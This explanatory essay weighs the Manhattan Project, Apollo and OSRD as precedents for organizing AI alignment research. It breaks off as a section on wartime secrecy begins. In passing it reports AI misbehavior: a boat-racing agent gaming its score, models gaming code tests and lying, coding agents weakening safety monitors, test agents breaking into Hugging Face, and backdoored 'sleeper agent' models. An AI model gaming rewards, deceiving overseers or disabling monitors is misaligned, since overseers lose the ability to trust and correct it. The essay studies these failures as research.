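# Historical Research Institutions as Models for Organizing Alignment Research

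## What alignment research is and why its organization is disputed

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Ten years ago, a few dozen people worked on it. Now the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have whole teams working on it, and there are smaller groups at government institutes, nonprofits and universities.

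Many of these researchers think the work is going too slowly, and people who want to speed it up often point to a past institution or project to copy. Some want a Manhattan Project, after the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. Others admire Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory where physicists invented the transistor, or CERN, the particle-physics center near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. These places had little in common. The Manhattan Project worked under military guard toward a single weapon, Bell Labs relied for decades on telephone revenue, and CERN publishes what it finds. To choose among them, a planner has to say what sort of problem alignment is, and the field doesn't agree on the answer.

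A boat-racing video game called CoastRunners gives a simple example of the problem. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play it. They wanted the system to race well, but they used the game's score as the reward, the number that training pushes a system to increase. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for completing the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock down the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

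In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes misalignment from a lack of capability. A system that loses a race because it is bad at racing lacks capability, while a misaligned system has the skill but pursues something else. Fixing the score would have corrected the boat's behavior, but a correct reward is not enough on its own. In a later experiment with a platform game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Researchers call specifying the right goal outer alignment and getting the system to pursue that goal robustly inner alignment, although Dung notes that some of them doubt the split is useful.

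Failures of this general kind now occur in working software. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

### Who does the research

Nobody keeps an official count of the people working on AI safety. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that those at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on Olson's column, counts roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI. The figure is uncertain because the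 four companies have no common definition of "safety" and a full-time count misses engineers who work on it only part of the week.

OpenAI measures its researchers' contributions to each subject in workweeks. By that measure, safety and alignment work grew 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks. EconoTimes reports that the company attributes the growth to new hires, staff who moved over from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

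Estimates for the whole field are even rougher. Tallies from team pages and staff lists suggest there were about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, including those at companies. University researchers may do far more work than these tallies capture. Based on an automated reading of titles and abstracts, AI safety accounted for about one in twelve papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, up from well under one in a hundred in 2019. That share can include papers on narrow topics that bear only loosely on realistic risks from AI.

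Governments also fund alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that opened in 2025 with about £15 million. *Announcing Geodesic Research* describes a much smaller group, whose founders set out to solve the specific problem of how best to prepare an AI model for the reinforcement-learning stage of its training, in which it learns by trial and reward.

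Some researchers think more effort on alignment would greatly reduce the risk from AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who puts the existential risk from misaligned AI at 7 percent if governments coordinate and invest heavily in safety. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try." The 7 percent is a personal judgment that no one can check. But Greenblatt's reasoning explains why organization matters so much to people in the field, since if effort reduces the risk, wasted effort leaves it higher than it needs to be.

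### The dispute over problem formulation

Researchers disagree most sharply at the stage of problem formulation, when they decide what exactly to solve and what would count as a solution.

AI companies usually treat alignment as engineering on current AI models. Researchers find out how a model misbehaves, change its training and test it again. Their standard tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters rank a model's answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Researchers train a second model to predict those rankings, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly.

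Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made the strongest recent case for the engineering view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Its subtitle adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Leike had not assumed that alignment would survive the move to heavy reinforcement learning, and the first AI models trained this way were worrying. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests that checked its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 often lied. The trend since then has encouraged the optimists. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that AI models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

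Those measures are a weak point. Anthropic's own alignment team concedes in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that current tests cover "relatively surface-level properties" and that many of the questions it would like to answer about an AI model are "vague or ill-defined." Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, makes the case for caution in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He regards most current AI models as pretty well aligned but worries about the stage at which people can no longer check the work.

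Anthropic's team states that difficulty formally. Let R* be the reward a perfect judge would give an answer, and R the reward that fallible human raters actually give. The gap, R − R*, may do little harm while an AI model knows less than its raters. But a model that can predict the gap can get more reward by exploiting the raters' mistakes than by being right, so training on R rewards answers that only look good.

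Engineers answer that they can study this in advance. In one experiment that Dung describes, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on feedback from the much weaker GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2. The result is hopeful, but the researchers could measure it only because they already had the correct answers. In a less hopeful experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard alignment training sometimes failed to remove the behavior.

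A second camp thinks this sort of patching cannot succeed without a theory that nobody has yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AI models rather than design them, and do not understand the result. Trial and error, they say, works in fields where people survive their errors, but people may not survive their first serious error with a system far more capable than its makers. In an earlier dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky imagined people trying to reach the Moon before anyone had worked out the laws of motion, a problem that bigger rockets would not have solved.

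The critics have a point that the field's concepts are unsettled. Dung reports that researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic," meaning that it lacks agreed theories, methods and terms, and he finds it unclear whether alignment has a single subject matter. But he thinks the label goes too far for experimental work, where researchers test a shared set of techniques and build on one another's results. AISI takes a middle position on reinforcement learning, calling for theoretical advances and empirical testing together.

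Dung's own argument belongs to a third formulation, on which alignment is partly a question of values. The statement that a training method made an AI model "more aligned" is what philosophers of science call a mixed claim, an empirical claim with a value judgment inside one of its terms. Suppose that users rate short, pleasant answers as helpful, but long, demanding answers would help them more. RLHF works well if "helpful" means what users rate highly, but worse than its published results suggest if it means what helps them most. So even the field's causal findings depend on whose idea of helpfulness the researchers adopted.

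The obvious reply is to divide the labor, so that philosophers or the public choose the goal and engineers work out how to instill it. Engineering results are then conditional on that goal. Dung reports that philosophers dispute whether this is tenable advice for scientists, and observes that alignment researchers mostly do not work this way. None of the abstracts of the experimental papers he discusses identifies any assumption as ethical. One canonical paper on RLHF left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined, for paid raters to interpret. Dung acknowledges that this evidence comes from a handful of papers, and engineers could fix these omissions without giving up the engineering view. Dung and Simon Friederich have since argued that a Manhattan Project for alignment would rest on a mistaken picture of the problem.

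Each formulation of the problem suits a different kind of institution. If the problem is engineering on present AI models, researchers need access to the best models and a great deal of computing power, which favors the companies or institutions of similar size. If the problem is a missing theory, a few people need years of freedom and perhaps little equipment. If values are part of the problem, Dung's remedies apply: researchers should state their value assumptions openly, the public should help scrutinize them, and people without strong commercial interests should have more say.

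### AI agents as researchers

All the precedents organized human beings, but AI agents, which are AI models that carry out many-step tasks on a computer, now do part of the research. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

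Success varied widely by type of job. Agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of the jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves AI models to users. OpenAI also cautioned, as EconoTimes noted, that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the independent nonprofit evaluator METR also conclude that these abilities are improving and becoming harder to measure.

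Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day that a human worked. But the underlying figure, 3.1 agent-workdays of effort per human workday, measures how long the agents ran rather than their output. It comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). OpenAI also reported there that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

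Automation makes any lesson about headcount less certain. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep AI agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Few university groups could afford that, so automation may widen the gap between the companies and everyone else. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the new bottlenecks. In alignment, those may well include formulating the problem, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

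OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it could also do alignment research. But the company says that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. A laboratory using such a system would have to consider whether its own research staff were the hazard it was studying, a problem no earlier laboratory faced.

### Five questions to ask of a precedent

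The Apollo program, which landed Americans on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, is a popular example of what money and resolve can do. Some 400,000 people worked on it at its peak. Five questions help determine how much of its success another field could reproduce.

Alignment has no clear moment of success like the Moon landing. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and anyone with a television could tell whether it had happened. Anthropic's team asks what would justify widely releasing an AI model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in controlled tests, and has no ready answer. AISI worries about systems that learn to behave one way in training and another in use.

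One question is whether the underlying science is settled. NASA could use Newton's mechanics to work out where to aim, but the engineers who built the Saturn V's main engines had no full theory of why the burning fuel became unstable. They set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until the flame recovered by itself. This supports people who favor an engineering approach, though the Saturn V engineers could accept wrecking engines on a test stand.

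Alignment research differs from NASA's work in who uses the results. NASA set the requirements, bought the hardware and flew it, whereas several rival companies have to adopt an alignment method in their products. Anthropic's team says it often meets researchers who struggle to identify work that AI developers will find useful for future systems.

Congress paid for Apollo, and the money began to shrink before the first landing. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked above 4 percent in 1966, and the agency later canceled the last three planned landings. Alignment research depends on company revenue, a few philanthropists and some government grants. It may also have less time. An institution that needs ten years to become effective would be ready well after OpenAI's 2028 target.

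AI companies compete with one another and keep part of their alignment knowledge secret. Apollo's contractors, by contrast, served one customer, and the law that created NASA required it to share its findings as widely as practicable. AI companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, because an alignment result can also improve a product. Dung points out that techniques such as RLHF also make AI models perform better on tests of cognitive ability. The founders of Geodesic Research have had to develop their research taste with advice from company researchers but no access to non-public information. Their announcement invites those researchers to send ideas they would like to see someone pursue in the open.

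## The Manhattan Project and calls to repeat it for alignment

People who want a crash program for alignment often cite the Manhattan Project, but the people who built the first atomic bombs had two advantages that alignment researchers lack. They had one customer, the US government, and they would know at once whether they had succeeded. The project's money came suddenly, but only after civilian scientists had spent almost three years, on a small budget, finding out whether anyone could build a bomb. Advocates of a crash program tend to picture the sudden flood of money and talent rather than this earlier work.

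### The fission program before the Army

In 1938 chemists in Berlin found that the nucleus of a uranium atom can split, or fission. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. Physicists saw that one fission might set off others in a chain reaction. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility seriously, and he appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

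The committee soon joined the civilian agency that became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most American war research outside the armed forces (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). The agency's leaders disagreed about whether to spend wartime money on fission, so they asked a panel of physicists with little stake in the subject to review it. The panel recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but warned that useful results were probably years away. Briggs asked for three times his previous budget, which still came to only a few hundred thousand dollars. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran OSRD, told Roosevelt that the case for a bomb rested on laboratory data alone and that separating uranium on a large scale might not work. Roosevelt told him to proceed.

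The main obstacle was getting the material for a bomb. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb needs the rare uranium-235, or else plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor (then called a "pile"). By May 1942 OSRD was paying for five ways to produce these materials. Three separated uranium-235 by its slightly lower weight, using centrifuges, porous barriers or magnets. The other two made plutonium in piles that slowed the neutrons with graphite or heavy water. Nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale, but the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five because the military thought Germany was probably after the same weapon and feared even a short delay.

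On December 2, 1942, Arthur Compton's group in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. This was a major achievement in physics, but the pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By the following spring the scientists had abandoned centrifuges, and they abandoned heavy water soon afterward. On May 1, 1943, OSRD transferred its fission contracts to the Army Corps of Engineers. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's new Manhattan Project, immediately redirected the research groups to engineering and production.

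Gross and Sampat put OSRD's total spending on fission at $19 million, through about a hundred contracts. By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, or more than a hundred times as much. Over half of that went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the two main uranium separation plants together cost nearly $1 billion, by the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Workers kept quitting and recruiters kept replacing them, so probably about half a million people worked on the project at some point during the war, though never all at once.

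Groves spent most of the Manhattan Project's billions on factories. This was a huge risk because no company had ever run such processes, but scientists had already shown in the laboratory what each plant was supposed to do. The same money today would buy alignment researchers an enormous amount of computing power, but they would still have to agree on what to run.

### How Los Alamos changed course

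The bombs were developed at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that J. Robert Oppenheimer directed. Designers had to bring pieces of uranium or plutonium together quickly, because a stray neutron could start the reaction early and melt the pieces before they met, a failure called predetonation. The obvious method was a gun that fired one piece into another. A less obvious method, implosion, used explosives to squeeze a ball of material from all sides at once.

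William Parsons, the Navy officer in charge of the laboratory's ordnance work, gave implosion a low priority and concentrated on the more familiar gun design. According to Atomic Archive's *Early Implosion Work*, Seth Neddermeyer ran the first implosion tests in relative obscurity and had trouble making the compression symmetrical. The mathematician John von Neumann visited late in 1943 and suggested that a much faster implosion would improve the symmetry and also prevent predetonation.

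In the summer of 1944 it became clear that the gun design would not work for plutonium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a pile would pick up extra neutrons and turn partly into plutonium-240, which makes predetonation more likely. He was right, and no gun could fire the pieces together fast enough. In the words of OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, implosion changed from "an intriguing possibility into a difficult necessity." Without it, the plutonium from Groves's giant plant at Hanford, in Washington State, would have been useless for a bomb.

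Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in July 1944. He put Robert Bacher in charge of a division that would experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and George Kistiakowsky in charge of another for the explosives, according to Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push*. The designers froze the uranium gun's design in February 1945 and trusted it enough to use it in war without a test. They had less confidence in the plutonium bomb and scheduled a test for July 4, according to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*. The test took place on July 16, about a year after the reorganization.

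The switch from the plutonium gun to implosion is probably the Manhattan Project's best evidence for a crash program with a fixed goal. Nobody had to debate whether predetonation mattered or whether a bomb that melted might count as a partial success. Measurements ruled out the plutonium gun before a weapon depended on it. Because Neddermeyer had kept working on implosion when his superiors thought it unpromising, Oppenheimer had another method to assign his staff to.

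Alignment researchers rarely get such clear results. "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that standard safety training can fail to remove misbehavior that researchers planted in a model, but it did not show that the same training would fail on models nobody had tampered with. Two laboratory directors could read it and draw opposite conclusions about where to assign their staff.

### What the calls ask for

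Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is the most detailed of the proposals that put safety first. Hammond concedes that "A Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics that seldom deserves the hype, but he makes an exception for AI. Under his plan, the government would compel the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and collaborate on alignment. It would build data centers with no connection to outside networks and require companies to train their riskiest AI models there. It would also open large AI models to academic researchers and run its own computing platform for government use.

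The restrictions would increase with risk. Companies could keep building products on existing AI models. To train a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, they would have to submit to audits and keep the trained model private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's secure centers.

Hammond wanted the government to speed up AI research rather than slow it down, by building models far more powerful than companies could afford. These would include some that officials had reason to think dangerous, so that researchers could see what was coming years ahead. He noted that GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, while the bomb had cost about $24 billion in today's money. He admitted that such a program might create a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to find out in a controlled setting. His plan therefore depends heavily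 on the controls working, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while they were being tested.

Similar calls ask for less government involvement and more researchers. Salon's *Why we need a "Manhattan Project" for A.I. safety* (2023) appeared within days of Hammond's post, soon after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds or thousands of full-time staff and computing resources to rival those of the top companies. It would pay enough to hire people away from making AI more capable, which would also slow that work. *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence* calls for combining the urgency of the bomb program with the international, humanitarian spirit of the Human Genome Project, though its proposer describes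 the plan as "insufficient, naive, and full of holes."

In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, technology entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt drew a more specific lesson from the history, asking the government to fund many neglected approaches to alignment at once. OSRD had similarly funded five routes, but it could drop the centrifuge when that fell behind because all five led to the same few kilograms of metal and anyone could compare their progress. Rosenblatt did not explain how an official would tell which approach to alignment was falling behind.

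The US government has mostly used the name "Manhattan Project" for goals other than alignment. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes this wording, which does not mention alignment. Rosenblatt praised the commission's urgency and wanted alignment added to its goal.

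Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had meanwhile predicted that a government project would happen whether or not anyone campaigned for it. In "The Project," part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that scientists at first dismissed Szilard's alarm about a bomb but accepted it as experimental results accumulated, and that the government acted once most of them agreed. He expects AGI to follow the same course.

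In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. President Trump made a similar comparison that November, when he launched the Genesis Mission. In his executive order he likened its urgency and ambition to the wartime project's and directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI to speed up discovery in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. The department's laboratories include Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which were founded for the Manhattan Project. But the Genesis Mission uses AI as a tool for science, so its success would reveal little about how to organize research on whether AI does what people intend.

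On December 4, 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) repeated the case for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project that Scott had made shortly before at a policy summit in Ottawa. Unlike Hammond, he sympathizes with efforts to slow the release of new AI models and buy time for regulation. *Against SURA* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses a plan that resembles a crash project, though he doesn't call it one. Leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, perhaps two months or six, and spend that time on alignment research with the help of AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but defends it as a fallback in case nobody can arrange a global pause.

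### One goal and one customer

Economists debated a Manhattan Project for climate change before the idea was proposed for AI. Academics were calling for one by 1998, and politicians later took up the phrase. *Technology policy and global warming*, by Mowery, Nelson and Martin, called such proposals "wrongheaded." The main reason it gave was that federal agencies had designed, funded and managed the Manhattan and Apollo projects, each to reach one specific technical solution, and the government was in effect the only customer for the results.

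Millions of customers have to choose clean energy over something that already works and is cheaper or better tested. Early versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable, and they improve because people buy them and learn from using them. A laboratory can therefore invent an excellent device that almost no one installs. Mowery and colleagues also point out that fossil fuel prices don't include the damage from emissions, so buyers have too little reason to switch.

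Alignment has much of the same problem. A company that releases a badly aligned AI model bears only some of the harm, and a safer training method may require money or time that a rival doesn't spend. A government laboratory might therefore develop a solution that nobody adopts. The comparison with climate change somewhat overstates this difficulty, though, because only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they adopted RLHF quickly when it made their products better as well as safer. Adoption is harder when a method makes AI models safer but worse as products. Hammond would deal with this by compulsion, and so at least recognizes that research alone would not be enough.

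The Manhattan Project also differs from AI development in what happens to the finished product. The US government kept control of the bombs, and a president must still personally order their use. AI companies sell access to their models, and people the developers never meet find uses for them. Gibbons writes that the nuclear comparison does help in one way, by drawing attention to how much now depends on the decisions of individual heads of AI companies. It is much less useful as a guide to containing the product.

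Some copies of the Manhattan Project have worked. Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid-19 vaccines, took explicit inspiration from it. As Gross and Sampat describe, the government coordinated private companies, ran trials of several vaccines in parallel and built factories before it knew which vaccines would succeed, and the program produced vaccines. The companies also had an agreed way to tell whether they had succeeded, which was counting who fell ill in clinical trials. Gross and Sampat still think the country would have done better with a broader effort that also covered tests, treatments and hospital practice. They regard OSRD as a whole, with its dozens of projects and several military customers, as a better precedent for such problems than the Manhattan Project alone.

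### What "solving alignment" assumes

*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* describes how people commonly talk about "solving alignment" as if it were a technical hurdle for a clever team at DeepMind or Anthropic to clear. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung criticize this view in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They find that people who talk this way often treat alignment as binary, a natural kind, mainly a technical and scientific problem, realistically achievable, and clearly operationalizable. They argue that each of these assumptions may be false.

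All five assumptions are roughly true of an atomic bomb, which is why the name "Manhattan Project" suggests them. A bomb either explodes or doesn't. Uranium-235 is a natural kind, a category that exists regardless of what people think, but "aligned" may be a label for several different qualities, such as honesty, obedience and restraint. An AI model can have a lot of one and little of another, and then there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it is aligned.

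Alignment is hard to treat as a mainly technical problem because it involves values. Physicists could build a bomb without settling what it should be used for, but deciding what counts as "helpful" requires a value judgment. Whether alignment is achievable is an open question, as it was for the bomb until the first test. The bomb builders could measure success much more easily, however. The most natural way to measure alignment is to test how a model behaves, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass.

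Friederich and Dung worry most that the framing may push public debate toward developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. The danger is clearest when alignment is treated as binary, because people who expect it to be solved on a particular day can justify racing toward that day and deploying freely afterward. If alignment comes in degrees and needs checking again with every new system, there is no such day. The US-China commission's use of the name fits this worry fairly well. But Scott wants an effort the size of the Manhattan Project along with a slower release of AI models, so the phrase does not always imply haste.

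Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment presumes a stable set of human values that nobody can identify, and that any version precise enough to work on has no solution. He adds that even a solution might not prevent serious harm, because alignment is usually framed as a property of one AI system, while much of the risk comes from interactions among many people and systems. This last point most weakens the case for a Manhattan Project for alignment. A laboratory that tested a thousand trading agents one at a time would approve them all if each faithfully followed its owner's instructions, but together they could still crash a market.

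A project could instead pursue goals narrower than "solving alignment" that have a clear test. For example, one team could plant a hidden behavior in an AI model and another could try to find it. A director could then compare several methods by whether they found the behavior and drop the weakest, much as OSRD did. But hidden behavior that arises on its own may look nothing like the planted kind, so the project could meet its target without getting better at finding it. Los Alamos could not have had this problem, because its target was the bomb itself.

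### How much the bomb scientists knew

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, around 2019) makes the most direct case against the analogy. Its first objection is that the hard scientific work came before the project. By 1942 the project's physicists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and they needed very little new physics. Atomic Archive's *Designing the Bomb* broadly agrees, though it stresses the difficulty of what remained. Physicists understood the theory of the weapon in outline when Los Alamos opened in early 1943, and the first explosion came 28 months after the first scientists arrived. Martin and Halina conclude that crash funding is a much riskier investment when the principles are unknown or still changing.

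Defenders of the comparison can answer that the bomb looks inevitable only in hindsight. Bush would not promise Roosevelt that it would work. Experts disagreed over whether the research deserved money, and the project pursued five routes because nobody could pick the right one. It still chose badly when it abandoned the centrifuge in 1943, since a design nobody had thought of at the time has made the centrifuge the preferred way to enrich uranium.

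In a discussion under a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether an atomic scientist in 1942 would have predicted success. Another, sanxiyn, replied that the uranium bomb had two main unknowns, how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast anyone could separate it. Early estimates of the amount varied by a factor of ten, but once the scientists had both numbers, they could divide the amount by the rate to calculate how long the job would take. They pursued the plutonium bomb as a gamble to save time.

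That answer is slightly too simple, because those estimates ranged widely enough to mean a weapon in one year or a weapon in ten. Even so, the bomb scientists shared a theory and were unsure of quantities within it. Alignment researchers are also unsure which quantities matter, and some doubt that the field has found the right concepts. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) likewise describes bomb theory as "considerably more advanced" at the start than the theory of aligned AGI is now.

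In his post, van Merwijk sketches how a Manhattan Project for alignment might happen, without taking a position on whether it would be a good idea. He imagines that leading scientists recognize the danger only a few months or years before AGI arrives, and that dozens of them join a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks the project would fail if it began in conditions like those of 2022, because too few top scientists shared an understanding of the problem and there was no roadmap that a large group could follow. He also doubts that more people would speed up conceptual progress much, so he thinks even forty of the best, with ample money, probably could not finish in a few years. In the meantime, he recommends research that makes the danger clearer to skeptical scientists and research that narrows the choice of approaches.

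More scientists have come to take the problem seriously since then, but the agreed roadmap that van Merwijk wanted still does not exist.

On this reading, alignment today may be closer to fission in 1940 than in 1943. OSRD's predecessor began with small contracts to measure basic constants, and its leaders asked outsiders to assess the work before expanding it. The Alignment Project in Britain looks somewhat like that early stage. According to UK AISI, the project has announced its first 60 grants and its funding has grown to £27 million. By the conversion that Martin and Halina use, OSRD's $19 million would be worth about $285 million today, several times the Alignment Project's funding.

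Their objection about money is now the most outdated. In 2019 they wrote that no government came near "Manhattan-like numbers" on any single AI project. Rosenblatt put spending on training AI models at $200 billion in 2024 alone, about seven times the bomb's cost in today's money. Very little of it goes to alignment. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that research on making AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment research. To change that ratio, the state would need only a way to redirect a small part of what companies already spend, not a new $30 billion.

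Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that debates over how similar AI is to nuclear technology miss part of the value of comparing them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that writers often use the comparison in ways that don't depend on close similarity. They borrow concepts from it, take warnings from failed nuclear policies, and use it to get people to consider ambitious proposals. This is a fair defense of studying the Manhattan Project, but it is less useful to someone who wants to build another one, because an institution has to work under the conditions it actually faces.

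### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the American program from the start. Germany had been the center of modern physics before the war, so the Allies reasonably assumed it had a head start. But Martin and Halina call Hitler's bomb project "a dud." Although Germany had kept some brilliant physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, it was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended.

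Critics of today's AI race take the Manhattan Project as a warning that a country can race as hard as it can against an opponent who has barely started. Such a race is also hard to stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first bomb test took place ten weeks later.

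In the project's defense, Roosevelt had to decide on what he knew in 1941, and underestimating the German program might have given Hitler an atomic monopoly. sanxiyn counted the project as a failure by its scientists' own standard, because the war in Europe ended before they had a bomb. Van Merwijk answered that the better standard was whether the Allies got a bomb before any Axis power, which they easily did. Both were judging the result. The mistake about Germany bears more on the decision to continue, which people seem to have hardly reconsidered once the evidence changed.

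For alignment, the German precedent has a more basic flaw. Roosevelt had to worry about who got the bomb first, but if a Chinese laboratory discovered a reliable way to align AI and published it, Americans would be safer. Alignment research is in a race with AI's growing capabilities, and a national program to build the most capable AI makes that race harder to win. Rosenblatt argues, however, that the best alignment research also makes AI more capable, so whoever solves alignment first will gain a lasting technological advantage. If he is right, governments as well as companies will have a reason to keep alignment results to themselves.

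A declared race could also provoke the other side. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), warned against an AI Manhattan Project in a 2025 article in The Economist, which CAIS lists as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*. Hatz describes a related argument that Hendrycks and colleagues made the same year, that rival powers might threaten to attack the computing infrastructure of any country that tried to dominate through superintelligence, in order to deter the attempt. Los Alamos was possible partly because other governments could not see it, whereas data centers large enough to build superintelligence are hard to hide.

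Hatz also reports a warning from the philosopher Toby Ord that applies to last-minute plans such as the one Alexander defends. Soviet spies learned a good deal of what scientists at Los Alamos knew. Ord argues that even with security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety work. He therefore rejects putting that work off until powerful AI is almost ready.

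The scientists who built the bomb also had little control over how it was used. In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago under James Franck wrote a report urging the government not to use it as a weapon of war. They expected an arms race and thought the bomb would be very hard to bring under international control. The government dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6. Martin and Halina think AI resembles the Manhattan Project only in this respect, since technical experts often have little say over how others use what they make. An alignment project under government control would face the same problem if its researchers concluded that an AI model was unsafe and the officials who had paid for it wanted to use it anyway.

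## Secrecy and compartmentalization in classified research

Unlike the Chicago physicists behind the Franck report, most people on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were helping to build. General Groves enforced compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what their task requires. The rule protected a great deal of information, but it also created a serious danger at one plant, and Groves let Oppenheimer relax it at Los Alamos, the laboratory with the hardest scientific problems.

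### Groves's rule

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security. A worker who knew only the dials in front of her could reveal little, by accident or on purpose. Groves wanted to keep the work secret from Germany and Japan, from the Soviet Union, though it was an ally, and from members of Congress who might interfere.

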